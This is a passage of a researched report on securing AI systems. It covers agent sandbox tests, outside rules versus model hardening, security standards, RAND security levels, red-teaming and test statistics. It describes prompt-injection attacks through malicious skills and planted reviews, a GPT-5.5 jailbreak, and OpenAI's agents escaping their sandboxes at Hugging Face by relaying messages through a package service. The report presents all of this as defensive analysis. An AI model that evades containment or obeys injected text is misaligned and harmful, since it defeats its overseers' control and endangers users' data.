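Few agents that people install today have protections like these. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-source assistants in May. The most popular is OpenClaw, which runs on the user's computer, connects to mail and chat accounts, and gains new abilities from "skills" that strangers publish. Within about six months of its release, researchers catalogued more than 100 security flaws in it, five of them critical. The other three are IronClaw, a rewrite that puts security first; Nanobot, a deliberately small program; and NemoClaw, from the chip maker Nvidia, which runs OpenClaw inside a protective shell.

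An operating system separates programs from one another and checks each request for a file or connection. Pirch and colleagues asked whether an agent's software restricts its model in the same way. They tried 16 attacks, either through a malicious skill or through someone allowed to chat with the agent, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three trials. For each agent, the table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied.

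| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which tools and code run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox around files, settings and passwords | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
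| Protection of logs and security checks | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxes made the biggest difference. OpenClaw has none by default and fell to all five attacks on files, settings and passwords, whereas the other three together fell to only two of 15. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw unchanged, stopped four of the five. Nanobot also did well, but the researchers had turned on its sandbox, which is off by default.

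None of the four separates what different tools and users put into the model's context, so one tool's output can influence everything that follows. In all of them, someone chatting with the agent could read another user's data and make the agent send messages to outsiders. IronClaw limits which web addresses some of its tools may contact, but an attacker could still make it fetch any page by another path. NemoClaw, which filters all network traffic at one point, blocked this.

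These attacks tested the software around the model more than the model's ability to spot a trick. Most of the tests used one open-weight model, Qwen3.5, but most of the attacks still worked when repeated on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. The results apply to the agents' May 2026 versions and recommended settings. An expert could configure the agents more tightly, but most people who install a free assistant won't.

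### What strict rules cost

Strict rules enforced outside the model block useful work, as the CaMeL results show, so people who work on hardening models have good reasons not to rely on such rules alone. The problem gets worse when a model reads several sources together, because nobody can tell which of them influenced its answer. A careful system must then apply every source's restrictions to the answer. After a few steps, almost everything carries every restriction and the agent can hardly do anything.

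The policy that a monitor enforces is also hard to write, because an agent's job changes with every request. The maker of a phone app, by contrast, knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs. Users tell agents things like "don't share anything sensitive", and no formal language defines "sensitive". A company can have a language model translate such requests into rules, but according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, nobody can yet guarantee that the translation is correct. If the rules are wrong, enforcing them gives users a false sense of security.

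Finally, rules don't help when the attacker wants something the policy permits. An agent allowed to choose a hotel can be manipulated into choosing one whose owner planted text in the reviews. Only better judgement by the model, or by a person, can prevent this.

Those who favour outside rules reply that hardening gives no guarantee. A model that resists 99% of today's attacks may resist far fewer next year, and nobody can predict which attacks will succeed. A policy can be read, checked and tightened, and if the monitor works correctly, forbidding one more action never permits another. The strongest evidence against them is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the agents used a shared package-download service to pass messages between sandboxes and reach the internet. The service could make connections that the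 agents could not, and nothing checked those requests. This gap in the enforcement doesn't show that enforcement is hopeless, but it does show how hard it is to make enforcement complete.

The two approaches limit different things, so they are less opposed than the debate suggests. Hardening reduces how often an attack succeeds, while outside rules limit how much damage a successful attack can do. A well-trained model may be enough if the worst outcome is a poor summary, but a low success rate is not enough if an attack could empty a bank account, because an attacker can keep trying or send the same text to thousands of agents.

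### Matching the defence to the task

A design like CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request and where mistakes can do serious damage, such as paying an invoice, booking a trip within a budget or sending a document to a named person. Companies that run the same few automated processes every day benefit most, because they can write the policy once and only have to describe a small set of tools.

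Fixing an agent's steps in advance works badly for open-ended tasks, such as researching a question on the web or repairing unfamiliar code, because each step depends on what the agent reads. For these tasks, a hardened model in a sandbox is more practical, provided that the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing and has few ways to send data out. The agent can then read hostile pages freely, and a person or a separate program decides what to do with its results.

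The hardest tasks to secure combine private data, text from strangers and a way to send things out, as an assistant with full access to a mailbox does. David C recommends a rule from an exchange between two software developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's invitation then couldn't search the mailbox, because the stranger isn't allowed to. To follow the rule, a company can use one agent to read outside messages and another to access private data, and pass only fixed fields such as dates and amounts between them.

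Companies should also record what their agents do. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their text, so a series of failed or unusual tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. He warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether, and against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

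## What security frameworks say about the limits of security

None of the defences against prompt injection guarantees security, and neither do the measures for staff, servers and software releases. Security standards don't promise it either. They call for adequate protection against named attackers and for systems that keep working after a part fails. Theory rules out certain general guarantees, although engineers have proved strong properties of small programs.

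### Adequate rather than absolute security

Many American companies and agencies use guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to design their systems. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (SP 800-160 volume 1, 2022) calls a system adequately secure when it meets a minimum tolerable level of security and is also "as secure as reasonably practicable" (section 3.2). Engineers can stop once the next improvement would disproportionately raise costs, delay the schedule or reduce performance. Safety regulators apply a similar test to railways and chemical plants.

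A developer that has spent heavily on encryption still fails NIST's test for adequate security if it leaves an unprotected copy of the weights on a server, because that is below any sensible minimum. The test also requires developers who meet the minimum to delete old copies and unused accounts, because doing so takes almost no effort. NIST lets the people with a stake in the system set the minimum, so two companies can both claim adequate security while defending against very different attackers.

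Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. They can show that they comply by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice (2025). Commitment 6 of the code's safety and security chapter requires each company to name the attackers it intends to stop. Under Measure 6.1, these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The company then chooses protections against those attackers, guided by the objectives in Appendix 4.

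A March 2025 draft of the code set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. In the final text, a company must also cover any other attackers it expects, so it can argue that a leading state isn't one of them. The code also exempts a model if anyone can already download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but not for tampering, which can harm the customers of a weak model too.

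OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. The two groups of attackers it requires them to defend against roughly match RAND's OC3. Anthropic has acknowledged that its protections are insufficient against sophisticated insiders, so even the code's minimum is demanding for a leading developer.

### Assume breach

Assuming breach means designing a system as if an attacker is already inside part of it. In section 2 of *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020), NIST tells companies to make access decisions as they would on "a network viewed as compromised". Companies no longer trust a machine just because it is in the office or on their network. Whenever a person or program requests a file, a component called the policy engine checks who is asking and from which device, and any access it grants lasts only for that session.

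A security team can apply the principle by assuming that an attacker controls one component, such as the experiment tracker, and working out what the attacker could reach next. If the tracker's account can read the folder with the weights, the team removes that permission. If the tracker stores a key to the build server, the team moves the key elsewhere. The team then repeats the exercise with the inference server, the security scanner and an administrator's laptop.

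In section 5 of the same document, NIST concedes that "No enterprise can eliminate cybersecurity risk" and lists ways to get around zero trust. An attacker who controls the policy engine can approve their own requests, and one who steals a credential can still access whatever its owner could. In October, the LiteLLM attacker similarly used an owner's token to switch off the code review rules.

*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (NIST SP 800-160, volume 2, 2021) deals with attackers who have already got in and mean to stay. Its goal is systems that can "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" attacks, and it describes 14 techniques. One is non-persistence, such as rebuilding servers from a clean copy every night so that an intruder loses his foothold by morning. Another is deception, such as planting a fake weights file that no legitimate program opens, so that any attempt to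 read it sets off an alarm. The rebuild fails if the intruder can alter the clean copy, and the fake file fails if he can learn which file it is.

Resilience of this kind suits a hospital or an electricity company better than the owner of a secret. A hospital that keeps treating patients during an attack has largely succeeded, but an AI developer can't undo the theft of its model weights. A developer that assumes breach therefore has to ensure that no single compromised part of its system can release the whole weights file.

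American agencies have recently applied the idea more widely. In October, the NSA (2026) published zero-trust guidance for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as the power and cooling systems in data centres. In the same month, the NSA, NIST and other agencies advised organisations on how to prepare for and manage AI incidents, which assumes that some will happen.

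The model itself is also a component to distrust. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes current best practice for agents as assuming that the model will misbehave and trying to limit the damage. Rescorla points out that a model can misbehave even when nobody is attacking it. Its designers can't reliably predict its behaviour on a new input, even one very similar to those in its training. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a model than for ordinary software.

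### Certificates that name an attacker

Under the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408, last revised in 2022), an independent laboratory tests a security product against attackers of a stated strength. The scale for this part of the evaluation runs from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and even the top level means resistance only to attackers with "high" attack potential, not to every attacker.

Evaluators measure strength by giving each attack points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. The easiest attack determines what the product can withstand. The table applies the published points to a hypothetical attack on a device that stores keys for model weights. In the last column, AI tools let a less skilled attacker finish sooner.

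| What the attack needs | Without AI tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months: 7 | One week: 1 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted documents: 3 | Restricted documents: 3 |
| Access to the product | Moderately difficult: 4 | Moderately difficult: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 24 | 15 |

An attack that scores 20 to 24 points requires an attacker with "high" potential, so the device withstands "moderate" attackers. If the score later drops to 15, a moderate attacker can succeed, and the device withstands only the class below. This can happen without any change to the device, and its certificate would normally remain valid for five years.

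A certificate also applies only under the conditions it specifies. In 2002, Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate, a respectable grade, for Windows 2000. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist, pointed out in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that the underlying requirements assumed well-behaved users and only "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security". The certificate did not cover determined criminals on the internet, and Microsoft kept fixing flaws that they could exploit. Buyers should therefore check which attacker and which surroundings the evaluators assumed before looking at the grade.

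### Theoretical limits on protecting models

It would be hard to rate a language model in this way, because evaluators can rarely be confident that they have found the easiest attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), NIST's classification of attacks on AI and defences against them, discusses the limits of the defences in section 4.1. Making a model more robust often makes it less accurate, and most defences cannot be proven to stop attacks not yet invented. When NIST published the previous edition in January 2024, co-author Apostol Vassilev said that anyone who claimed to have solved the theoretical problems was "selling snake oil".

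Researchers have proved some of these limits. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), Florian Tramèr showed that a filter that reliably spots manipulated images could be converted into an image classifier that withstands manipulations half as large. The conversion would take far too much computing power to be practical, but it means that claiming to have built such a filter is about as ambitious as claiming to have built such a classifier, which researchers have struggled for years to do.

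*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a language model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some prompt will bring that behaviour out, and longer prompts can make it more likely. Training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it would therefore always leave some prompt that triggers it. The proof relies on simplified assumptions about how models behave. It also doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find the prompt, which matters more in practice than whether one exists.

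Attackers can also avoid asking for anything forbidden. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) describes users who split a forbidden task into innocent questions and combine the answers themselves. A filter that judges each answer separately has no basis for blocking any of them. A developer can review a user's whole history instead, but a careful user will spread the questions across several accounts or companies' models.

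### Why no general test finds every leak

Ordinary access control also has theoretical limits. *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), by Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman, describes it as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and a list of rights in each cell. A fixed set of commands can change the table. For example, one command might let a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it. The researchers asked whether a computer could always determine if some sequence of commands would put a right in a cell where it doesn't belong.

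In a hypothetical case, Lena, an engineer, has no right to read a model's weights but can edit the build script. The build server runs that script with its own rights, which include adding members to the group that can read the weights. Lena can therefore write a script that adds her to the group. A reviewer who checked the rules one at a time might approve each of them and miss this route to the weights.

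In a system with a handful of accounts, a computer can try every sequence of commands. But if commands can also create new users and files, the table can grow forever and the search may never end. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no other method works for all such systems either. They showed that the table can simulate any computer program. The rights in its cells represent the program's memory, each command carries out one step, and the forbidden right appears only if the program stops. A method that could find every leak could therefore also determine whether any given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

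The result applies only to methods that must work for every possible access system. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also found that the question can always be answered if each command makes only one change, or if nobody can create new users or files, though computing the answer may take very long. Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder (1977) found a fast method for a simple system in which rights spread only in a few set ways. Amazon uses automated reasoning to check its cloud customers' access rules, for instance to find out whether the rules let the public read stored files.

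A developer can keep the access system around its weights simple enough to analyse, though it can't rely on a universal leak detector. Few accounts should be able to change the system's rules, and nothing should create new accounts automatically. Keeping the system this simple becomes harder as companies let agents start other agents and issue tokens to them.

### What proof can do for a small core

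The strongest assurance available is a mathematical proof about one particular program. seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) presents a computer-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof rules out classes of flaws that attackers use to take over other systems, such as buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Researchers later proved that seL4 can also stop one program from reading or changing another's data.

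The original proof took about 20 person-years, including research and tools. Linux has more than 30 million lines of code, so proving the same about it at that rate would take tens of thousands of person-years, which makes this kind of proof practical only for small programs.

The seL4 proof also depends on assumptions. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, a little hand-written machine code and the processor all worked correctly. Researchers later verified the compiled program too, which removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. In January 2018, other researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in many common processors that let a program use the timing of operations to work out data it had no right to read. The seL4 proof contained no mistake, but it didn't cover timing, and these processors didn't behave as Klein and colleagues had assumed.

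DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against a professional attack team in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Its researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The team had taken over the original quadcopter but failed to take over the rebuilt one, even with six weeks and the source code. On the helicopter, the researchers gave the team full control of the part of the onboard computer that ran the camera. The attackers could crash its software, but seL4 kept them from reaching the flight controls.

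These tests are good evidence that a verified core can hold even when the attacker starts inside the machine, but weaker evidence that it would hold against a state. A small team working for six weeks is much closer to RAND's OC2 than to OC5, and the tests didn't include jamming the radio or bribing a mechanic.

AI developers could use the same methods for the program that limits outgoing data, the interpreter that runs an agent's plan or the monitor that checks its tool calls. These components are small, and engineers can define their correct behavior exactly. Nobody can yet prove that a large model is safe in this sense, partly because nobody can specify what it should do in every situation.

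### The encryption warning of December 2026

Encryption depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. On 2 December 2026, the NSA announced that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It called this, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, a "significant threat". It didn't identify the companies, the systems or the discoveries.

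On the same day, the NSA joined CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director in stating that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. This wording does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but some years away. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presents the two statements as a disagreement, but also quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who thinks they are "answering different questions". The joint statement is about whether attackers can break encryption today. The NSA is also worried about attackers who record encrypted data now and expect to read it later.

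Two separate discoveries added to the confusion. Anthropic had announced two days earlier that an unreleased model had made progress on mathematical problems behind post-quantum cryptography, the newer algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, an attacker would need a quantum computer to use the method, and the threat remains largely hypothetical. But a US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning was about a different discovery, according to the Journal article carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official wouldn't say which companies had come forward.

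Gupta wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards, which goes further than either official statement. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. Because the details are still secret, outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries are a practical attack or a first step towards one.

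A company can still work out whether it should hurry. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, proposed a simple test. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the years until somebody can break it. The company is too late if

x + y > z.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's weights stay sensitive for two years, replacing the encryption takes three, and an attacker will be able to break the old encryption in four. Since 2 + 3 is more than 4, the data the company sends in the third year is at risk, because it will still be sensitive when the attacker can read it. If AI shortens the four years to two and a half, everything the company sends under the old encryption after the first six months is at risk. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows how much, if at all, the recent discoveries shorten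 the time until the old encryption can be broken.

The test is about secrecy, and signatures pose a different problem. An attacker can forge them only once he can break the algorithm, but the devices that check them may remain in use for many years, and their owners may be unable to change the algorithm later. The NSA therefore tells buyers to insist on quantum-resistant signatures for firmware.

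Digital signatures may matter more to an AI developer than the encryption of stored files. Companies usually encrypt stored data with a single shared key, and quantum computers threaten this method much less than the public-key methods used for signatures and key exchange. Developers use signatures to control which code a weight enclave may run, to confirm that a remote chip is genuine, and to authenticate software updates. If all of these rely on the same algorithm, one mathematical discovery could undermine several layers of defence at once.

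The NSA also advises companies to list every place where they use cryptography and make sure they can switch algorithms quickly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats this agility as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. The failure of SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum encryption, supports this view. SIKE had survived years of public review before Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core. Companies can also combine an old method of exchanging keys with a new one, as several browsers already do, so that an attacker has to break both to read recorded traffic.

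Shamir's view is that attackers typically bypass cryptography, and this is still the easiest way to steal a model. An attacker who can bribe an engineer or use a forgotten key doesn't need a new mathematical attack. AI could make his rule less reliable, because a mathematical attack, once found, may work on millions of systems with little extra effort, while a bribe gives access to only one. Replacing the encryption also creates new ways to bypass it, because hurried engineers will install new code and leave some old settings switched on.

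### Can a developer withstand a leading state?

RAND's experts ranged from those who thought the SL3 measures would stop even an OC5 operation to those who thought nothing could seriously hinder one. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

This dispute is partly about definitions. SL5 is supposed to stop most top-priority operations, not all of them, so a pessimist can expect a state to succeed somewhere eventually without contradicting it. The dispute is also about whether every theft has to pass through the same bottleneck. If the weights can leave only through a connection that hardware keeps slow, a state with fifty zero-days still has to wait for the transfer. A pessimist will reply that a state can recruit the people who maintain the hardware.

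Intelligence agencies have failed to protect their own secrets, which supports pessimism about security. Edward Snowden copied documents from the NSA, and in 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. In 2017, WikiLeaks published tools stolen from the CIA. The CIA's internal report on that theft estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, so an insider can take files as large as a model's weights. The CIA did not notice the theft until the tools appeared online about a year later. The investigators wrote that if a state had taken the data and not published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

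But the same report attributes the theft to shared administrator passwords, a lack of controls on removable media and missing activity monitoring. RAND's lists and the SL5 draft address all of these. The theft shows that a leading agency failed to apply known measures, but not whether those measures would have worked. The investigators' remark about silent theft is more worrying for the optimists, because a developer that claimed SL5 and saw no theft for five years wouldn't know whether it had stopped every operation or missed a successful one.

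The SL5 Task Force argues that leading developers can be ready by 2028 or 2029 if they start now. Thiergart and colleagues tie the date to the expected arrival of automated AI research, which OpenAI has announced for 2028. Their confidence comes partly from the people involved. The technical group has 100 members, and the draft thanks a former NSA cybersecurity director and the security chief of OpenAI, though neither necessarily endorses all of it.

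The draft builds largely on existing rules. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and based its building rules on American rules for rooms that hold classified information. The building rules include two-door entrances to stop anyone following an employee in, and shielding against radio leaks. A company that mainly fears theft of weights and keys could apply fewer of the building rules than one that also fears sabotage or theft of research.

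The draft's three main open questions, how to vet staff, detect poisoned data and secure long-distance links, are harder to solve than securing buildings. A company could avoid long-distance links by training each model at a single site, but it still has to hire people and can hardly train a leading model without outside data. Vetting staff depends on new laws or agreements, and detecting poisoned data depends on research breakthroughs. No developer can ensure that either will happen by 2028.

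The Task Force also aims only for the option of reaching SL5. With two leading developers reportedly still at SL3 or just below in December 2026, SL5 by 2029 seems conceivable for a single site where a company uses a model only for its own research, but far less likely for a model that serves millions of customers from many data centres. In either case, the developer could not prove that its security would stop these attackers until one of them had tried and failed, and it might never learn of the attempt.

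Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that developers should worry less about SL5 than about keeping out terrorists and insiders. They expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance, and very strong security would make that threat less credible. Their priority makes sense for models that could help someone build a weapon, but less sense for a model that automates AI research, because a state has the computers and engineers to exploit such a model and a terrorist group doesn't.

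Rescorla's argument is about misusing models rather than stealing them. He thinks it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users", because safeguards on hosted models are only modestly effective against such users. Anyone the safeguards stop can switch to an open model, whose behaviour nobody can restrict. He therefore recommends concentrating on the consequences of misuse.

His argument is stronger for abilities that open models already have than for the newest abilities of closed ones. By his own account, the best Chinese models have historically lagged six months to a year behind, though some recent ones are competitive on certain tasks. While a closed model is ahead, stealing its weights is a way to get those abilities without safeguards, so there is still reason to protect the weights as well as deal with the consequences.

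### Why imperfect security can still be worth its cost

If a leading state could eventually defeat every defence, a company might conclude that it should save its money. Manufacturers of safes have never reasoned this way. They sell safes with ratings such as TL-15 and TL-30, which mean that skilled testers with tools could not open the door in 15 or 30 minutes of work. The safe only has to hold until the guards arrive. In general, a defence protects an asset if

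delay > time to detect + time to respond.

The same calculation applies to model weights. At 1 megabit a second, a thief needs 19 days to copy the most useful tenth of a two-terabyte model. A security team will stop the theft if it notices within ten days and cuts the connection within two, but probably not if it reads its logs only once a month. Detecting the theft faster helps as much as slowing the connection, and neither has to be perfect.

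Delaying a thief is useful even if the theft eventually succeeds. The computing power needed to match a given model has historically halved about every eight months, so after t months an equal model costs 2^(−t/8) times as much to train as the original, or 35% after a year. A defence that holds for a year therefore removes about two thirds of what the thief would have saved on training. Delay also gives others time to prepare. For example, if a model can find software flaws, its developer can have them fixed before anyone else has such a model. Delay helps much less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and detectors can take many years.

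Higher costs also force an attacker to choose among targets. A leading state can mount many OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Spending $10 million on an OC4 operation is well worth it to steal a model that cost $200 million to train. If the developer reaches SL4, the state has to use one of its few OC5 operations, and will do so only if it wants the model more than its other targets. This achieves little for the world as a whole, though, if the state steals a similar model from a less careful company.

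Security can cost more than it is worth. Suppose a set of measures costs $20 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of theft from 30% to 20%. The measures are worth buying if a theft would cause more than $200 million of damage, because a 10-point reduction then prevents more than $20 million of expected damage a year. This is true even though a 20% chance of theft remains. But if the harm from a stolen model would be so great that even a much smaller chance is unacceptable, no affordable measure may be enough, and the company has to consider whether to train the model at all.

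## Testing the defences, preparing for a breach and accepting the remaining risk

Once a company has decided which attackers to defend against and built its defences, it has to test whether those defences work. Tests can reveal weaknesses, but they can't prove that nobody will get in, so the company also has to prepare for a successful attack and decide whether it can accept the remaining risk.

### Letting the testers choose the route

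A red team attacks a company's systems at the company's request. If the company asks the team to test one component, such as the filter that blocks dangerous questions, the team can measure how often that component fails. If the company instead sets a goal, such as copying the model's weights, and lets the team go through any program, person or building to reach it, the team can also find ways around the hardened components.

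*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook how models, users and surroundings interact. These narrow tests do find real weaknesses. According to Digital Today, testers took about six hours to find a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and then got dangerous answers to every malicious prompt they had prepared. But this result doesn't show whether a thief could copy the model.

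A test of one component also can't show that some requests never reach it. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the company's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The filters could have passed every laboratory test during that time. To find the gap, somebody had to list every way to reach the model and try a forbidden question through each.

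In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a broader test on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and websites for its user (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). CAISI's experts studied the system before its release and attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown software flaws, but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made both useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a prompt injection, and the full attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

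Separate tests of the software and the model might have missed this route, because it depended on weaknesses in both. But the exercise covered only one product and didn't test whether an outsider could bribe an OpenAI employee or copy the weights. OpenAI also doesn't state how many attempts the 50% is based on.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse over the same months and sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. By testing the product from end to end, it found settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI had given the testers models without some of their guardrails, let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers lack these advantages, so the testers found weaknesses faster than an outsider would have.

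*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes exercises that begin by giving testers generous access and reduce it in later rounds. The early rounds expose as many flaws as possible, and the later ones show which of those flaws an attacker with less access could use. The paper's example for these exercises is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used only public tools and off-the-shelf equipment to simulate attacks on American military networks and infrastructure. The existing defences proved inadequate even against these simple attacks.

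Testing a whole system takes several methods. Yang and colleagues recommend fixed rules to detect known flaws in servers, AI models to read the code of tools, long conversations to test a running agent, and large sets of attack prompts to test the model. A company that uses all four still needs people to try to combine the results, as CAISI did.

Testing should also start early. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming practitioners, describes testing as "the last pass", which begins when development is largely complete. By then, managers resist findings that would require a redesign. One practitioner's team, testing weather prediction software, got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI. A company can fix such a flaw much more cheaply while it is still designing the system.

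### What RAND asks testers to do

RAND adds more demanding tests at each security level:

| Level | Main tests added |
|---|---|
| SL1 | The company's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | An accredited outside firm attacks the system before anyone calls it secure; the company pays strangers who report flaws and sends its staff fake phishing emails |
| SL3 | A well-funded, elite outside team gets the design, the code and an employee's login; others test the buildings |
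| SL4 | Programs and people inside the protected area try to get the weights out; the outside team has experience with foreign intelligence services |
| SL5 | A permanent team of top specialists searches for zero-days in the system |

The employee's login at SL3 lets the team test what an insider could do. At SL4, a program inside the protected area constantly tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. If it succeeds, the isolation has failed. But a simple program can only try the ways out that its author thought of. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. This supports using RAND's other SL4 test, in which people start from the server that holds the weights and look for creative ways out.

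RAND also wants testers to attack each independent layer of security separately, as if all the others had already failed. If one layer fails, the whole system fails the test, even though the remaining layers would have stopped the attack. An attacker with many zero-days may already have a way through those layers, and testing all the layers together could leave the weak one undetected for years.

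### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose that testers attack a system 300 times and never succeed. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%.

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, after n failures in a row the upper limit is about 3/n. This may sound reassuring, but if the rate were 1%, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would succeed with a probability of

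1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95.1%.

A system that a patient attacker would almost certainly break could therefore produce the same test result. The table shows how many failures are needed for a more useful conclusion.

| Failed test attempts | Success rate is below (95% confidence) | Attacker's chance in 300 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 26% |
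| 17,500 | 0.017% | 5% |

The last column gives the worst case that the tests haven't ruled out, and the true chance may be much lower. To be 95% confident that an attacker has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, testers need about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will make. They can automate that many attempts against a chatbot, but they can't stage 17,500 break-ins at a data centre.

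Testing two layers of defence separately takes fewer attempts than testing them together. If testers attack each layer 300 times and every attempt fails, each layer probably stops at least 99% of attacks. If the layers are also independent, at most one attack in 10,000 should get through both. Showing this by attacking both layers together would take about 30,000 failed attempts. Separate tests don't support this estimate if the layers can fail together, for example because one stolen password opens both.

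Companies can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Towards the end of its work with OpenAI, UK AISI could still find attacks that evaded the full moderation system, but only by triggering many warnings along the way, which would probably get an ordinary user banned. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a ban comes after ten attempts, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding before the ban. If he opens 30 accounts, he gets 300 attempts and a 95% chance.

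These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If testers try 300 versions of one idea, the attempts aren't independent and may amount to little more than a single test. An attacker's chance of success can also rise from one attempt to the next, because failures show the attacker what to change. For example, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that uses AI to rebuild and redeploy its tools automatically whenever a security product detects them.

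The calculation can greatly underestimate the risk, as Kurakin and colleagues' prompt-injection tests show. Gemini 4 Argon withstood all 15,000 attempts by weaker attacking models. By the rule of thumb, an attacker with 320 attempts should then have succeeded in at most about 6% of scenarios, but attackers running on Argon itself succeeded in 34%.

A test report should state who attacked, with what access, for how long and by which methods, along with the number of failures. Repeat tests should include old attacks, to check that earlier fixes still work, and new ones, to find flaws the old attacks can't reveal. For its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran attacks that had worked in earlier testing and added new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

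### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two teams that examine the same system can also estimate what both have missed. Meta hired two security firms to examine WhatsApp's Private Processing, a service that lets an AI model summarise private messages inside confidential-computing hardware. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on it, according to CyberInsider, and Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks. heise online's *Writing Help* adds NCC Group's 21 findings to Trail of Bits' 28 to get 49 vulnerabilities, but some flaws may be in both lists.

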